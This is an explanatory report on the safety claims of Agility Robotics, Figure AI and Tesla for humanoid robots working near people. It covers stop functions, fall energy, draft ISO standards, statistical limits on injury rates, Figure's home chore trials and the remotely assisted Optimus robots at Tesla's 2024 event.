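# What humanoid robot companies claim about safety around people in homes and workplaces

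## How robots are made safe near people, and what Agility Robotics claims for Digit

A humanoid robot has a torso, two arms and usually two legs, and is built to work in places made for people. Makers shipped about 2,500 humanoids in 2024. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) cites a projection of around 82,000 for 2026. Most robots now at work are older and simpler machines, such as arms that paint car bodies. Factories protect people from these machines by running them inside a fenced area called a workcell, which nobody enters while the robot is running. Makers of humanoids want to remove the fence. Agility Robotics, Figure AI, Tesla and 1X all say that their humanoids are safe to have near people or soon will be, and all four have given dates.

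A robot can hurt people through its motion alone, by running into them, crushing a hand against a shelf or falling on someone kneeling beside it. It can also hurt them because its software picks the wrong action. Limits on speed and force help with the motion but help less with a wrong action, which the robot may carry out within every limit. Peggy Johnson, Agility's chief executive, said in McKinsey's podcast interview *Meet your robotic coworker* that AI "can hallucinate" and that a machine as heavy as a humanoid must not act on a wrong answer. Even a low error rate can produce many mistakes. In an example from Rachman and colleagues, a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day.

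Engineers deal with some of this through functional safety, the part of a machine's safety that depends on dedicated controls, such as an emergency stop button, working when something else fails.

It also matters whether a person or software is controlling the robot. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot from a distance, often with a headset and hand controllers. A task is autonomous when the robot's software carries it out with no person steering. An intervention is any moment when a person has to take over, correct or restart the robot. A film of a robot at work can look the same whether a person or the software is in control, so film alone is poor evidence of what the software can do safely.

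### Why cutting the power can make a robot fall

The usual way to stop a malfunctioning machine is to cut its power. A robot arm bolted to the floor then locks its brakes and stays in place, but a two-legged robot may fall over because it has actively controlled stability, meaning it can balance only while it is powered and computing. The fall most endangers people standing close by, who are also the most likely reason for the stop.

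The energy of such a fall is easy to estimate. It is E = mgh, where m is the robot's mass, g is the acceleration of gravity (9.81 m/s²) and h is the height of the centre of mass. Johnson told McKinsey that the Digit then in use, Agility's fourth version, weighed about 160 pounds, or 73 kg. If its centre of mass sits 0.9 m above the floor, roughly half its height, then

E = 73 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 640 joules.

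Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, weighs 284 pounds (129 kg), according to *Agility Launches Digit 5* (Koetsier, 2026). Johnson had said that the next robot would be "a little bit heavier", but it is more than three quarters heavier. With the same assumption about the centre of mass, its fall releases about 1,140 joules, as much as a 23 kg load (the most that Digit 5 can lift) dropped from five metres. Both energy figures are upper limits, since the centre of mass never drops quite to floor level and the joints absorb some of the energy during the fall. Even so, the energy of such falls is why 1X gives its home robot NEO a light, soft body, and why the roboticist Rodney Brooks has warned people to keep their distance from full-size walking robots.

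Another option is to replace the legs with a wide wheeled base, which keeps the robot upright with the power off. *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a Bloomberg report on Digit 5 published in Claims Journal, describes legged humanoids as more unpredictable than comparable wheeled machines and a bigger safety risk near people. The report cites no injury data, but the physics supports the claim, at least for wheeled robots that don't have to balance. Agility says it uses a human shape because the robot has to fit places built for people, such as the narrow aisles where Johnson expects it to stock shelves.

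### What the standards cover

No finished safety standard exists for robots that must balance to stay up. ISO, the international standards body, is writing one, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability. In mid-2026 it was a committee draft, an early stage in which the responsible committee reviews the text before a wider vote. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, published by Novanta, a company in the working group, says the work began in July 2025 and is expected to take three years. On that timetable, the standard would appear around mid-2028, some months after Agility plans to put Digit 5 on general sale.

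The draft applies only to industrial environments, which it defines as workplaces where the public is excluded or has restricted access. It excludes homes, as well as robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under an operator's control. A household robot that someone drives remotely is therefore excluded for both reasons. For non-industrial use, the draft refers to other standards, such as ISO 13482, which covers personal care and service robots. The draft covers only the robot itself. A second part, which ISO will develop separately, is to cover how companies fit such robots into a particular application.

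ISO standards are voluntary, but the European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) is law. It replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Agility plans to expand in Europe from early 2027, so the new rules will apply to Digit 5 there almost from the start.

Agility helps write the ISO standard and leads some of the related projects. This is normal, since few people outside the companies have run such robots for long, but it means that firms are shaping requirements they will have to meet.

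### From the emergency stop to the workcell

The most detailed account of Digit's safety design is Agility Robotics' own essay, *Built for the Real World*, published before Digit 5 came out. It goes through the steps in order and is fairly candid about what went wrong.

By the third generation of Digit, the only functional safety feature was a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but the robot fell when communication between the two failed. So the company moved the safety function to a programmable logic controller inside the robot, a small industrial computer that only supervises the robot. This computer can intervene if the main control system has a software bug or makes a bad decision.

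Agility also gave Digit a category 1 stop. After someone presses the stop button, the motors keep their power until the robot can come to rest without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Digit makes the same stop if it loses communication. Staff at customers' sites also have a handheld control pendant from Agility that lets them intervene.

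The company judged that all this was still not enough to protect people nearby, and every Digit it has deployed works behind physical barriers. One reason is that a safety computer can stop the robot for a person only if it receives a signal that the person is there. The Digits now in service cannot detect people, according to New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* (2026), so the barriers protect people instead, without any AI.

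The people around Digit are there to stop it, and Agility does not say that they steer it. Johnson told McKinsey that Digit 4 walks to its charging station when its battery runs low and then returns to work, so nobody has to oversee it. Neither the interview nor the essay gives the number of interventions, so an outsider cannot tell how often Digit works a full shift without human help.

*New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* (Pearl, 2026) reports that an earlier, caged Digit passed an inspection in November 2025 that Agility advertised as "OSHA-recognized". OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, does not inspect robots for their makers, but it recognizes private laboratories that test equipment. According to New Market Pitch, one of these laboratories examined Digit at a customer's site. The result is evidence about that installation, but it cannot be applied to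 a heavier robot with different legs that works with no barrier.

### Digit 5 and the plan to remove the barrier

Agility uses the term "cooperative safety" for what comes after the workcell, when the robot shares a space with people without barriers but stays a safe distance from them. The definition doesn't cover people touching the robot or the robot handing them things, a limit that headlines tend to leave out.

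In the part of its launch announcement that Pearl quotes, *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* (15 September 2026), Agility Robotics claims that the robot uses AI algorithms and several kinds of sensor to detect people continuously, and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". Lights and sounds warn people before it moves. Koetsier also describes a third layer, an independent safety controller.

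Sitting down makes a robot's fall less energetic. Because E = mgh, halving the height of its centre of mass halves the energy of a fall. Once it is sitting stably, the robot can also cut power to its motors without toppling. But sitting takes longer than cutting the power, so the robot has to detect a person early enough to finish sitting before they come close enough for it to fall on them. For a machine 1.81 m tall, that distance is at least its own height.

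Safety therefore depends on detecting people reliably. Agility runs the detection function on NVIDIA's IGX Thor computer, part of NVIDIA's Halos safety platform. In the older design, a sheet of plexiglass still separated Digit from workers if the AI failed. The new design has no such barrier, so a missed detection can lead directly to dangerous motion. An independent controller can catch a crashed program or a lost signal much more easily than it can catch the sensors' failure to register a person.

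In its essay, Agility recognizes that AI in a safety role needs measured performance, including detection of its own failures, and monitoring after deployment, so that the company notices when a model gets worse or meets conditions nobody foresaw. But the essay contains no measurements. Agility does not report what a factory's safety manager would want to know first: how often the system misses a person, at what distance, and whether someone crouching behind a pallet counts as a hard case.

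A later partnership with FORT Robotics, which makes safety controls, may help with the blind spots. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes the October 2026 partnership, which gives a human manager a pendant that stops a robot immediately. It also gives Digit information about its surroundings beyond what its own sensors detect. A ceiling camera, for example, can see around a corner that blocks the view from the robot's head. This makes safety depend partly on how each customer equips its building.

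The launch reports by Bloomberg, Pearl and Koetsier name no outside body that has approved Digit 5 for work without barriers. NVIDIA says that TÜV Rheinland, UL Solutions and other certifiers recognize its Halos inspection laboratory as part of their certification process, but Digit 5 itself would still have to go through that process. The standard for robots like Digit 5 is also unfinished.

### "We have solved it"

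Johnson told McKinsey that cooperative safety was a hard problem but "we have solved it". Digit 4 was the current model at the time, and she said Agility would introduce its successor "at the end of next year".

Customer delivery dates have slipped. OODA Loop's *Agility Robotics sharpens safety focus* reports that by November 2025 Johnson was describing a first prototype in the laboratory and aiming for full commercial availability in early 2027. In August 2026, eWeek's *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* reported that early units would reach customers in December 2026, with wider deployment after Agility had gathered operational and safety data. A month later, the company was promising its first customers access in the first half of 2027, according to Фокин (2026), *Андроид Agility Robotics присел при опасном сближении с людьми*, in the Russian science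 magazine N + 1. Koetsier expects wider availability in late 2027.

These delays suggest that Johnson used the word "solved" too early, when Agility had, at most, a method that its own engineers believed in. Delays of this size are common in robotics, and a company is right to wait for safety data before it sells widely.

Agility has strong commercial reasons to believe that Digit can work safely without an enclosure. Daniel Diez, its chief business officer, told Bloomberg that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs its own 10-by-20 plexiglass enclosure. Agility had about $1.8 million in revenue in 2025 and an operating loss of $140 million. It has also been raising money from the public through a merger with Churchill Capital Corp XI, a company created to take another firm public. secwatch.observer's *SEC declares effective Churchill XI/Agility Robotics S-4* (2026) reports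 that the US securities regulator declared the merger's registration document effective on 13 October 2026. Radar Digital's *Agility Robotics approves merger and prepares Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the deal was approved and that trading was planned to start on 5 November.

The same filings cite more than $300 million in committed orders for Digit 5. GeekWire examined the first filings in June and found that the sum came from one three-year contract for 1,000 robots, placed by a single customer that Agility has not named. The sum also depends on Agility reaching certain milestones. The contract is some evidence of demand for an uncaged humanoid, but very little evidence of whether Digit 5 is safe.

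### What 65,000 hours can show

The figure Agility quotes most often is 65,000 hours of operation. In Robotics 24/7's *Agility Robotics goes public, merges with Churchill Capital Corp XI*, the company presents these hours as a demonstration that Digit can operate safely and reliably in live production. Digit does simple, repetitive work for customers including the car-parts maker Schaeffler, the logistics company GXO and Toyota Motor Manufacturing Canada. At Schaeffler's plant in South Carolina, for example, a Digit moves machine parts into an industrial washer.

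Digit's operating hours are substantial evidence of its reliability, but weak evidence that it can safely share a floor with people, because earlier Digits logged those hours behind barriers. A working barrier keeps injuries near zero however the robot behaves.

Even if there had been no barriers and nobody had been hurt in the 65,000 hours, the record would be compatible with a robot that injures somebody about every 22,000 hours. This estimate comes from the statistical rule of three. If an event has not happened in n hours, then with 95% confidence its true rate is below 3/n per hour. (The 3 comes from solving e^(−x) = 0.05, where 0.05 is the chance of seeing no events.) For 65,000 hours, the bound is 3/65,000 per hour. Injury statistics in the United States use a base of 200,000 hours, about what 100 full-time employees work in a year, and on that base the bound is roughly 9 injuries.

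US warehouses have in recent years recorded roughly five injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours. That rate isn't directly comparable with the bound for Digit, because it counts every recordable harm to a worker, from strained backs to forklift accidents, per hour that people work, while the bound covers only harm done by the robot, per hour that the robot runs. Any injuries from robots would add to the existing rate, though robots could also lower it by taking over lifting that used to hurt people. That benefit must be measured separately.

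Better evidence could arrive quickly. Lowering the bound to one injury per 200,000 hours requires 600,000 hours without an injury. A fleet of 1,000 Digits working the 20-hour days that Agility advertises would log that many hours in a month. The robots would have to spend those hours near people, without barriers, and Agility would have to publish the injuries and near misses along with the hours. The drawback is that a fault shared by all 1,000 robots would also emerge on the factory floor within weeks.

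### Industry before homes

Agility argues that humanoid robots should work in factories before they enter homes. Its essay explains that in an industrial building the company can make assumptions about the people and the space, such as that workers are trained and visitors do not wander in, and then check them. From there Agility wants to move to restricted areas such as the back rooms of hospitals and shops, then to counter service, and only later to places where anyone may walk up to the robot. Each step requires better technology and stronger proof of safety. The essay says that competitors whose demonstration robots bump into people or children "have not prioritized their safety architectures".

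Damion Shelton, Agility's co-founder and chairman, made the same case to the US Senate in March 2026. In his *Statement before the Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness* (Shelton, 2026), he draws on self-driving cars, where safety has often lagged behind technical ability, and concludes that the industry owes the public "a solid safety argument backed by data". He also mentions that security researchers found a flaw in a Chinese humanoid, sold in the United States for under $20,000, that lets an outsider control it remotely. Shelton was speaking for a company with Chinese rivals, but the flaw matters for any robot in a home, where no site manager stands by with a stop pendant. He also loosely describes Digit as handling materials "alongside human coworkers", although every Digit in the field was behind a barrier at the time.

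The engineering argument for starting in industry is good, because a stop function that has worked through three shifts a day in a car plant is better proven than one that has worked at a trade fair. The injury record will apply less well to homes, because factory robots work among adults who know the rules and wear proper shoes. Factories have no toddlers, dogs or toys on the stairs, and a detection system trained on warehouse workers may do worse with a child lying on a carpet. ISO also separates industrial settings from homes. Agility seems to accept the difference, since its essay asks for more evidence at every stage and puts the home last on the list, with the word "eventually" and no year.

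## Figure AI: the BMW factory pilot and the move into homes

Figure AI is trying to reach homes much sooner than Agility. Brett Adcock founded the company in California in 2022 and is its chief executive. In 2025 its second robot, Figure 02, was loading sheet metal at a BMW plant. By September 2026 the next model, Figure 03, was making beds in rented houses. Figure has published numbers from both places, though they mostly measure how much work the robots did.

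### How Helix turns an instruction into movement

Figure's robots run on Helix, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. Figure's *Helix*, a post from February 2025, describes the first version, which controlled only the upper body. That version combined two neural networks, because a network large enough to interpret a scene such as a kitchen is too slow to control a hand.

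The slower network has 7 billion parameters (numbers set during training) and runs seven to nine times a second. It takes in a camera image, the positions of the wrists and fingers, and the instruction. In one of Figure's examples, the instruction was "Pick up the desert item", and the right object was a toy cactus. The network condenses this into a list of numbers and passes it to the faster network, which has 80 million parameters. The faster network combines the list with fresh camera images and sends new target positions for the wrists, fingers, torso and head 200 times a second. Both networks run on processors inside the robot, so Helix works without a wireless link.

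The faster network can therefore work for up to a seventh of a second from an outdated reading of the scene. A robot walking at 1.2 metres per second, the top speed of Figure 03, covers 17 cm in that time. The delay is small, and the faster network also receives the images, so it can react to a moving hand before the slower one updates. It matters more that both networks are learned, and either can be wrong. Figure's post doesn't mention a separate safety controller like the one Agility built into Digit, but the robots may well have one, since the post is only about the AI model.

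Figure trained the first Helix on about 500 hours of teleoperation. Operators steered the robots through many different tasks, and another AI model labeled clips of the results with the instruction that would have led to each action. Helix then learned to reproduce the operators' movements from the images and instructions alone. After training, Helix chooses each movement from the camera images without an operator, so a robot that learned from teleoperated examples can still be fully autonomous at work. But the robot is limited by its examples, which probably include few emergencies because skilled operators seldom come close to hitting anyone.

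### What the later versions changed

For sorting parcels, Figure gave the fast network depth perception and a "sport mode", which the company's *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics* describes as a way to work faster than the people who demonstrated the task. The extra speed is useful in a warehouse, but collision energy rises with the square of speed, so a hand that moves 20% faster hits with 44% more energy.

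Figure also began to replace teleoperated examples with recordings of people going about their own tasks. Brookfield, a property company with more than 100,000 homes, gave Figure places to record. In *Project Go-Big*, a robot learned from human video alone to find its way through cluttered rooms. Rodney Brooks doubts that robots can learn dexterity from video.

Helix 02, which Figure released in January 2026, extended control to the legs. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, a new learned layer for balance and movement replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. VnExpress' *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task* reports that Figure trained this layer in simulation and on more than 1,000 hours of human motion data. In the demonstration, a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes with no human intervention, closing a drawer with its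 hip and lifting the dishwasher door with its foot. The hands are therefore no longer the only parts to watch, since any part of the body may now deliberately push against something. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that Figure did not give error rates or say how many attempts the film took.

Helix 02 learned from data that Figure had collected in the places where the robot would work. Helix 2.5, released in September 2026, is meant to work without such data. It learns first from Index, Figure's collection of recorded human activity, to which more than 90,000 people contribute each week, according to *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026). Index grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second, as much as 2,100 people could produce by recording around the clock.

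### The BMW pilot

At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, Figure 02 took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and put them on a fixture, where conventional robot arms welded them. The robot had to place each part within 5 millimetres of its target position. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, from November 2025, reports more than 1,250 hours of running time, 90,000 parts loaded and 30,000 cars over an 11-month deployment.

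Figure does not say how many robots it used. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) reports two, though the totals appear to reflect one robot working at a time. With ten-hour shifts, 1,250 hours is 125 shifts, or 25 five-day weeks. That fits Figure's mention of "six months of daily runtime" and suggests that much of the 11 months went into setup and testing.

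The output was also lower than earlier publicity may have suggested. According to BimmerLife's *Humanoid Robot Figure 02 Flexes Upgrades at BMW Plant Spartanburg* (2024), the robot makes up to 1,000 placements a day, and Adcock predicts that this "will only improve". The 2025 totals average 720 parts a shift. The two numbers don't contradict each other, because the earlier one is a peak, but the average is the better guide to what the robot did for BMW. BMW Group had presented its first trial with Figure as a way to explore possible uses for humanoids. Two robots doing one task is still the scale of a trial, even if the cars they helped to build were for sale.

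Figure's targets were for the robot to finish each cycle within 84 seconds, load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles, and get through each shift with no interventions. The company does not report whether it met any of them. Dividing the running time by the number of cars gives one car every 150 seconds, but stops elsewhere on the line could explain the difference. Figure writes that "every intervention logged" helped it design the next robot, so there were some interventions, but it doesn't say how many.

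It is also unclear whether a fence kept people away from the robot. Figure does not mention one in its account. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) shows Figure 02 at the plant with safety fencing behind it, but that fence may have been there for the welding arms, which would need one anyway. If people did work next to Figure 02, and if it hurt nobody, its record would still be consistent with an injury about every 420 hours, by the rule of three. That bound is about 50 times weaker than the one from the 65,000 hours Agility's robots worked behind barriers.

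During the BMW pilot, the forearm broke down more often than any other part. For Figure 03, the company therefore removed a circuit board and moving cables from the wrist and connected the motor controllers directly to the main computer. This is also a modest safety improvement, because a wrist that stops receiving commands can drop a sheet of metal or a pan of hot water.

### Figure 03 and the physics of a softer robot

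In October 2025, Figure unveiled Figure 03, which it designed with homes in mind. The robot is 173 cm tall and weighs 61 kg, according to Fox. It can carry 20 kg, and it has soft, washable coverings, a camera in each palm and fingertip sensors that respond to a force of three grams. AutoInformed quotes Adcock describing the "soft components" as "designed for enhanced safety".

The lower weight helps if the robot falls. With its centre of mass at half its height, Figure 03 releases up to

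E = 61 × 9.81 × 0.87 ≈ 520 joules,

less than half as much as Digit 5. That is still about twelve times its energy when it walks at top speed (44 joules), so people nearby have more to fear from a fall than from a robot that walks into them.

Soft coverings reduce the force of a blow by bringing the moving part to a stop over a longer distance, since the average force is the energy divided by that distance. Suppose that a hand and forearm with an effective mass of 2 kg hit someone's head at 3 metres per second, with 9 joules of energy. If they stop within 5 mm, the average force is 1,800 newtons. If padding lets them stop over 20 mm, it is 450 newtons. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements of Figure 03. Padding helps much less when the arm keeps pushing, for example when it pins someone against a kitchen counter. The robot then has to limit the force of its motors, or something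 has to stop them, and the fingertip sensors can't help if the elbow is pushing.

### The Gruendel lawsuit

Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in November 2025. According to Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026), he alleges that Figure fired him after he warned executives, including Adcock, that its robots were "powerful enough to fracture a human skull". A Figure spokesperson replied that the company had dismissed him for "poor performance" and would discredit his allegations in court. As of early December 2026, no trial had tested the claims.

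Gruendel's lawsuit alleges that Figure's robots were dangerous and that the company dismissed him for warning about them, but a verdict on the dismissal might not settle how dangerous the robots were. A court could find that Figure had good reasons to dismiss him even if his warning was correct, or that it punished him for a good-faith warning even if the robots were less dangerous than he thought.

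The claim about skulls is plausible. A machine of this size that can lift 20 kg has motors strong enough to do serious harm, as do many machines that people use every day. The more important questions are whether something reliably keeps the robot from using that strength against a person, and what happens when that protection fails. Figure could answer much of this before the lawsuit is decided. Makers of robot arms for shared workspaces already measure the force of a collision with an instrumented target and compare it with limits for each part of the body. The same test on Figure 03, with and without its coverings, would show how much protection the soft parts give. The results would also be more current than the lawsuit, since Gruendel's warnings predate at least a year of changes to the robots and their software.

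### Thirty unfamiliar homes

The best evidence of what Figure's robots can do in a house comes from the launch of Helix 2.5 on 17 September 2026. Adcock (2026) announced on X that Figure had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and was doing tasks there "without any new training". The robot tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reports that no one teleoperated the robot and that the evaluation was blind.

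*Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (박정환, 2026), written in Korean, has the fullest breakdown of Figure's results. Figure ran 140 trials of each chore and gave no credit for partial completion. Figure also tested a model with the same design and the same training on the chores, but without prior training on Index.

| Chore | What counted as success | Helix 2.5 | Without Index |
|---|---|---|---|
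| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Making a bed | Pillows and duvet in place, duvet spread out | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| All three | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

Figure reports a 9% success rate without Index in its text, but the counts in its chart work out to 8%. The improvement is large either way, and Index very likely caused it, since the two models differed only in whether they had learned from Index.

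极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that others in the field deny that the model generalizes at all. That seems too harsh, since the robot made two in every three beds in houses it had never seen, but Adcock's phrase also overstates what the test showed. Figure had trained the robot on all three chores elsewhere, with a separately tuned version of the model for each, so only the houses and objects were new. The test gives no reason to expect the same robot to do a chore it hasn't been trained on, such as cleaning an oven.

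For a household, 56% is a low number. If the trials were independent, three chores in a row would all succeed with a probability of

0.564³ ≈ 0.18,

or about 18% of the time. Using the separate rates for the three chores gives 17%. Trials in the same house are probably not independent, since a cramped or dark house makes every chore harder, and that would push the true figure up. It cannot go above 40%, the success rate for tidying alone.

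The strict scoring understates how well the robot performs single actions. If its success with each toy is independent, a success rate of about 94% per toy is enough to clear 14 toys 40% of the time. Safety, though, depends on how the robot behaves over many actions. A 6% failure rate is only a nuisance when failure means a toy left on the carpet, but dangerous movements would be unacceptable even at a far lower rate.

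The test does include one safety rule. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that a trial counted as a failure if a person had to intervene for safety even once. The 237 successful trials therefore needed no such intervention. Another 183 trials failed, but 腾讯科技 does not report how many failed for this reason, or whether the robot touched or nearly touched anyone. The table would count a towel that missed the basket and a robot that someone had to grab before it fell as one failure each.

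Even a complete list of interventions would need to be reported separately from the success rate, because safe behavior can lower that rate. A robot that freezes whenever a child runs in will run out of time on more chores, since Figure allowed only a minute per toy, and a robot that keeps going would score better. People were present some of the time. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a film from the test in which a person hands the robot a basket. But Figure's staff, unlike a visiting grandparent, knew what the robot was about to do.

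The 420 trials are also few for estimating injury risk. If nobody was hurt in any of them, the rule of three puts the injury rate below one in 140 chores, with about 95% confidence. A family that gave the robot three chores a day would reach 140 in under seven weeks.

Figure expects more data to improve the robot, and it has some evidence for this. It trained four models on increasing portions of Index, the largest eight times the size of the smallest. Each doubling reduced the error in predicting the robot's next movement by an amount that Figure could forecast. 腾讯科技 also reports Figure's caveat that general-purpose humanoids remain an unsolved problem. A smaller prediction error probably helps the robot fold more towels, but whether it also reduces injuries depends on whether the recordings show the robot what to do when someone gets in its way.

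### Adcock's dates for the home

In February 2025 Figure described Helix as "immediately ready for commercial deployment", on the grounds that it ran on the robot's own low-power processors. In a podcast interview released on 16 November 2026, Adcock said he hoped a Figure robot could do several hours of chores in any home "in the next sub six months, perhaps even sooner", but stressed that he could not promise it. Modern Robotics puts the end of that period at roughly May 2027.

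By early December 2026, the robots had tried three chores in 30 rented houses and succeeded in 56% of trials. A session of several hours might contain 20 such chores, and a robot would need a success rate of about 97% per chore to have an even chance of finishing them all without a failure. A lower rate could be enough if the robot noticed its mistakes and tried again, which it sometimes does. In the film that 智东西 describes, it misses an object and then picks it up from another angle. Six months is still very little time to improve that much from 56%, although the earlier rise from 8% shows that one change in training can make a big difference.

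Adcock's target covers only what the robot can do, and he has set no date for selling it to households. He says Figure would sell it only after proving that it is safe and reliable. That condition is sensible, but he has not explained what would count as proof. He also says families would probably lease the robot, which would make it easier for Figure to take back a faulty one. In September 2026, when Figure agreed to spend $3.5 billion on computing power, he named data and compute, but not safety, as the main things keeping its robots out of "every home in the world".

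Figure may already have enough robots to produce some of the proof. Adcock says that "well over a thousand" robots share its campus with 700 to 800 staff. If 1,000 of them moved freely among the staff for eight hours every working day, they would take 15 weeks to log 600,000 hours, the same number Digit needs. Those hours would be weaker evidence about safety in homes, because toddlers are far less careful around robots than staff at a robot company are. Modern Robotics notes that Figure has published few numbers from its deployments, and that nobody outside the company has tested its robots in a home.

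## Tesla Optimus: Musk's promises and the 2024 "We, Robot" event

Tesla has promised more for its humanoid robot, Optimus, than Figure has for its own robots, but has published less about it. Most of what outsiders know about Optimus's safety comes from remarks by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, and from a few public demonstrations. At the best known demonstration, the "We, Robot" event in October 2024, guests chatted and played games with robots that people were partly controlling remotely.

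### "You can run away from it"

When Musk announced the robot in August 2021, he said Tesla was designing it so that "you can run away from it and most likely overpower it", as quoted by The Drive. According to InsideEVs, the planned robot was 173 cm tall, weighed 57 kg and had a top speed of five miles (8 km) an hour. Musk said the limits would be mechanical, which is the best part of the promise because no software fault or hacker can make a motor exceed what its hardware allows.

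The robot's top speed of five miles an hour is a jogging pace, so most healthy adults could outrun it, but a toddler or someone with a walking frame could not. Running also doesn't help a person whose hand is already in the robot's grip, and it doesn't help much if the robot falls. By the estimate used for Digit and Figure 03, a fall at the planned weight would release up to about 480 joules, more than three times the robot's kinetic energy at top speed. The promise that people could overpower the robot is harder to keep, because a robot weak enough for most people to overpower would struggle with heavy factory work. Tesla does not seem to have published a force limit that would show how it balanced the two.

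At the TED conference in April 2022, Musk described a chip inside the robot that nobody can update remotely, and commands that deactivate the robot immediately, according to Quartz. Teslarati quotes him calling the part a "localized rom chip" and giving "stop stop stop" as an example of what a person might say. ROM is read-only memory, so an attacker who took over thousands of robots through a software update could not delete the stop command. This would guard against attacks like the one Shelton warned the Senate about, but Tesla could not use an update to correct a mistake on such a chip either.

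The Vibes' *No Terminator* (2022) reports that Musk described a stop button that nobody can tamper with at Tesla's AI Day in September 2022. A year later, he mentioned a remote control and the owner's phone as ways to stop the robot. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla shares Optimus robot’s AI progress* (2023) also notes a red button on the back of the robot's neck in a Tesla film.

All these controls depend on a person noticing the danger and being able to act. Someone pinned against a kitchen counter may not be able to reach the back of the robot's neck, and a small child couldn't. The remarks also don't cover how Optimus would avoid falling over after a stop. Tesla appears to have published no technical safety document, or even an essay like Agility's on Digit. Outsiders can't tell whether the current Optimus contains the chip, whether it comes to rest before its motors lose power, or how reliably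 it detects people.

After the 2022 presentation, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, argued that nobody can expect a humanoid to be safe in a home until it has common sense, and that Musk had no credible plan for providing it. AI models have far more everyday knowledge now than in 2022. A stop button still can't replace that knowledge, because someone has to see the robot make a mistake before pressing it.

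### The evening of 10 October 2024

Tesla held "We, Robot" near Los Angeles, mainly to present its Cybercab robotaxi. The Optimus robots walked out beside a self-driving van, danced, and then served drinks at booths, according to *Optimus bots take the stage in Tesla’s ‘We, Robot’ event* (2024). Guests played rock, paper, scissors and posed for photographs with them, according to Fortune (2025). On stage, Musk promised that Optimus would be able to teach, babysit children, walk the dog and fetch the groceries. Deseret News (2024) quotes him as adding, "Whatever you can think of, it will do." He did not mention that people were helping the robots remotely, according to Benzinga's *Tesla's Optimus Robots Were Remotely Assisted By Humans At 'We, Robot' Event*.

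Some guests learned of the human assistance by asking the robots. In one video, a robot's voice answers, "Today, I'm assisted by a human; I'm not yet fully autonomous." TechSpot points out that the voice stumbled over the word "autonomous", which suggests a person was speaking into a microphone. The videos spread on X within a day or two. Entrepreneur's *‘Not Yet Fully Autonomous’* quotes a livestream viewer who accused Tesla of misleading millions of people, though TechSpot found that many guests did not feel misled. Dan Ives, a financial analyst at Wedbush, called the event "jaw-dropping".

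*Tesla Optimus Bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024), a Bloomberg report carried by Malaysia's The Star, gives the clearest account of what the robots did on their own. Unnamed people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the robots used AI to walk without outside control, while employees stationed elsewhere oversaw many of the interactions with guests.

People were therefore almost certainly speaking through the robots. It's less clear whether they also controlled the robots' hands. Bloomberg's sources said that people remotely controlled "some capabilities" but did not list them. One guest who posted a video of the drinks service said a human was assisting, while another thought the bar robots were running on their own because they moved more stiffly than the rest. Both could be right if Tesla used operators for only some robots or only some of the time. The Los Angeles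 Times reported that Tesla may have used operators because Musk asked for the robots late in the planning.

Tesla did not immediately respond to Bloomberg. A week after the event, it posted a video on X promoting the robot's abilities, according to Axios' *Tesla Optimus humanoid robot needed human help at AI event* (2024). A later video could not establish who had controlled the robots at the event.

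Using operators was probably the safer choice. An operator who sees a guest lean in for a photograph can hold the robot's arm still, which software in 2024 was much less likely to do reliably. None of the reports mentions an injury, but that is better evidence about the operators than about the software. The software did handle the walking, when a robot can fall on someone, but the evening was short. Even 100 robot-hours without an injury would be compatible, by the rule of three, with a rate as high as one injury every 33 hours.

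Doubts about teleoperation continued. When Tesla showed Optimus practising martial arts in October 2025, Musk wrote that the movements were "AI, not tele-operated". When an Optimus fell over at a public showing two months later, Fortune mentioned the hidden operators of 2024 in its report. Tesla has also shown the robots handing out water bottles, a simple task for which they relied heavily on teleoperation, according to Electrek's *Musk admits no Optimus robots are doing ‘useful work’ at Tesla* (2026).

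### Forecasts and outcomes

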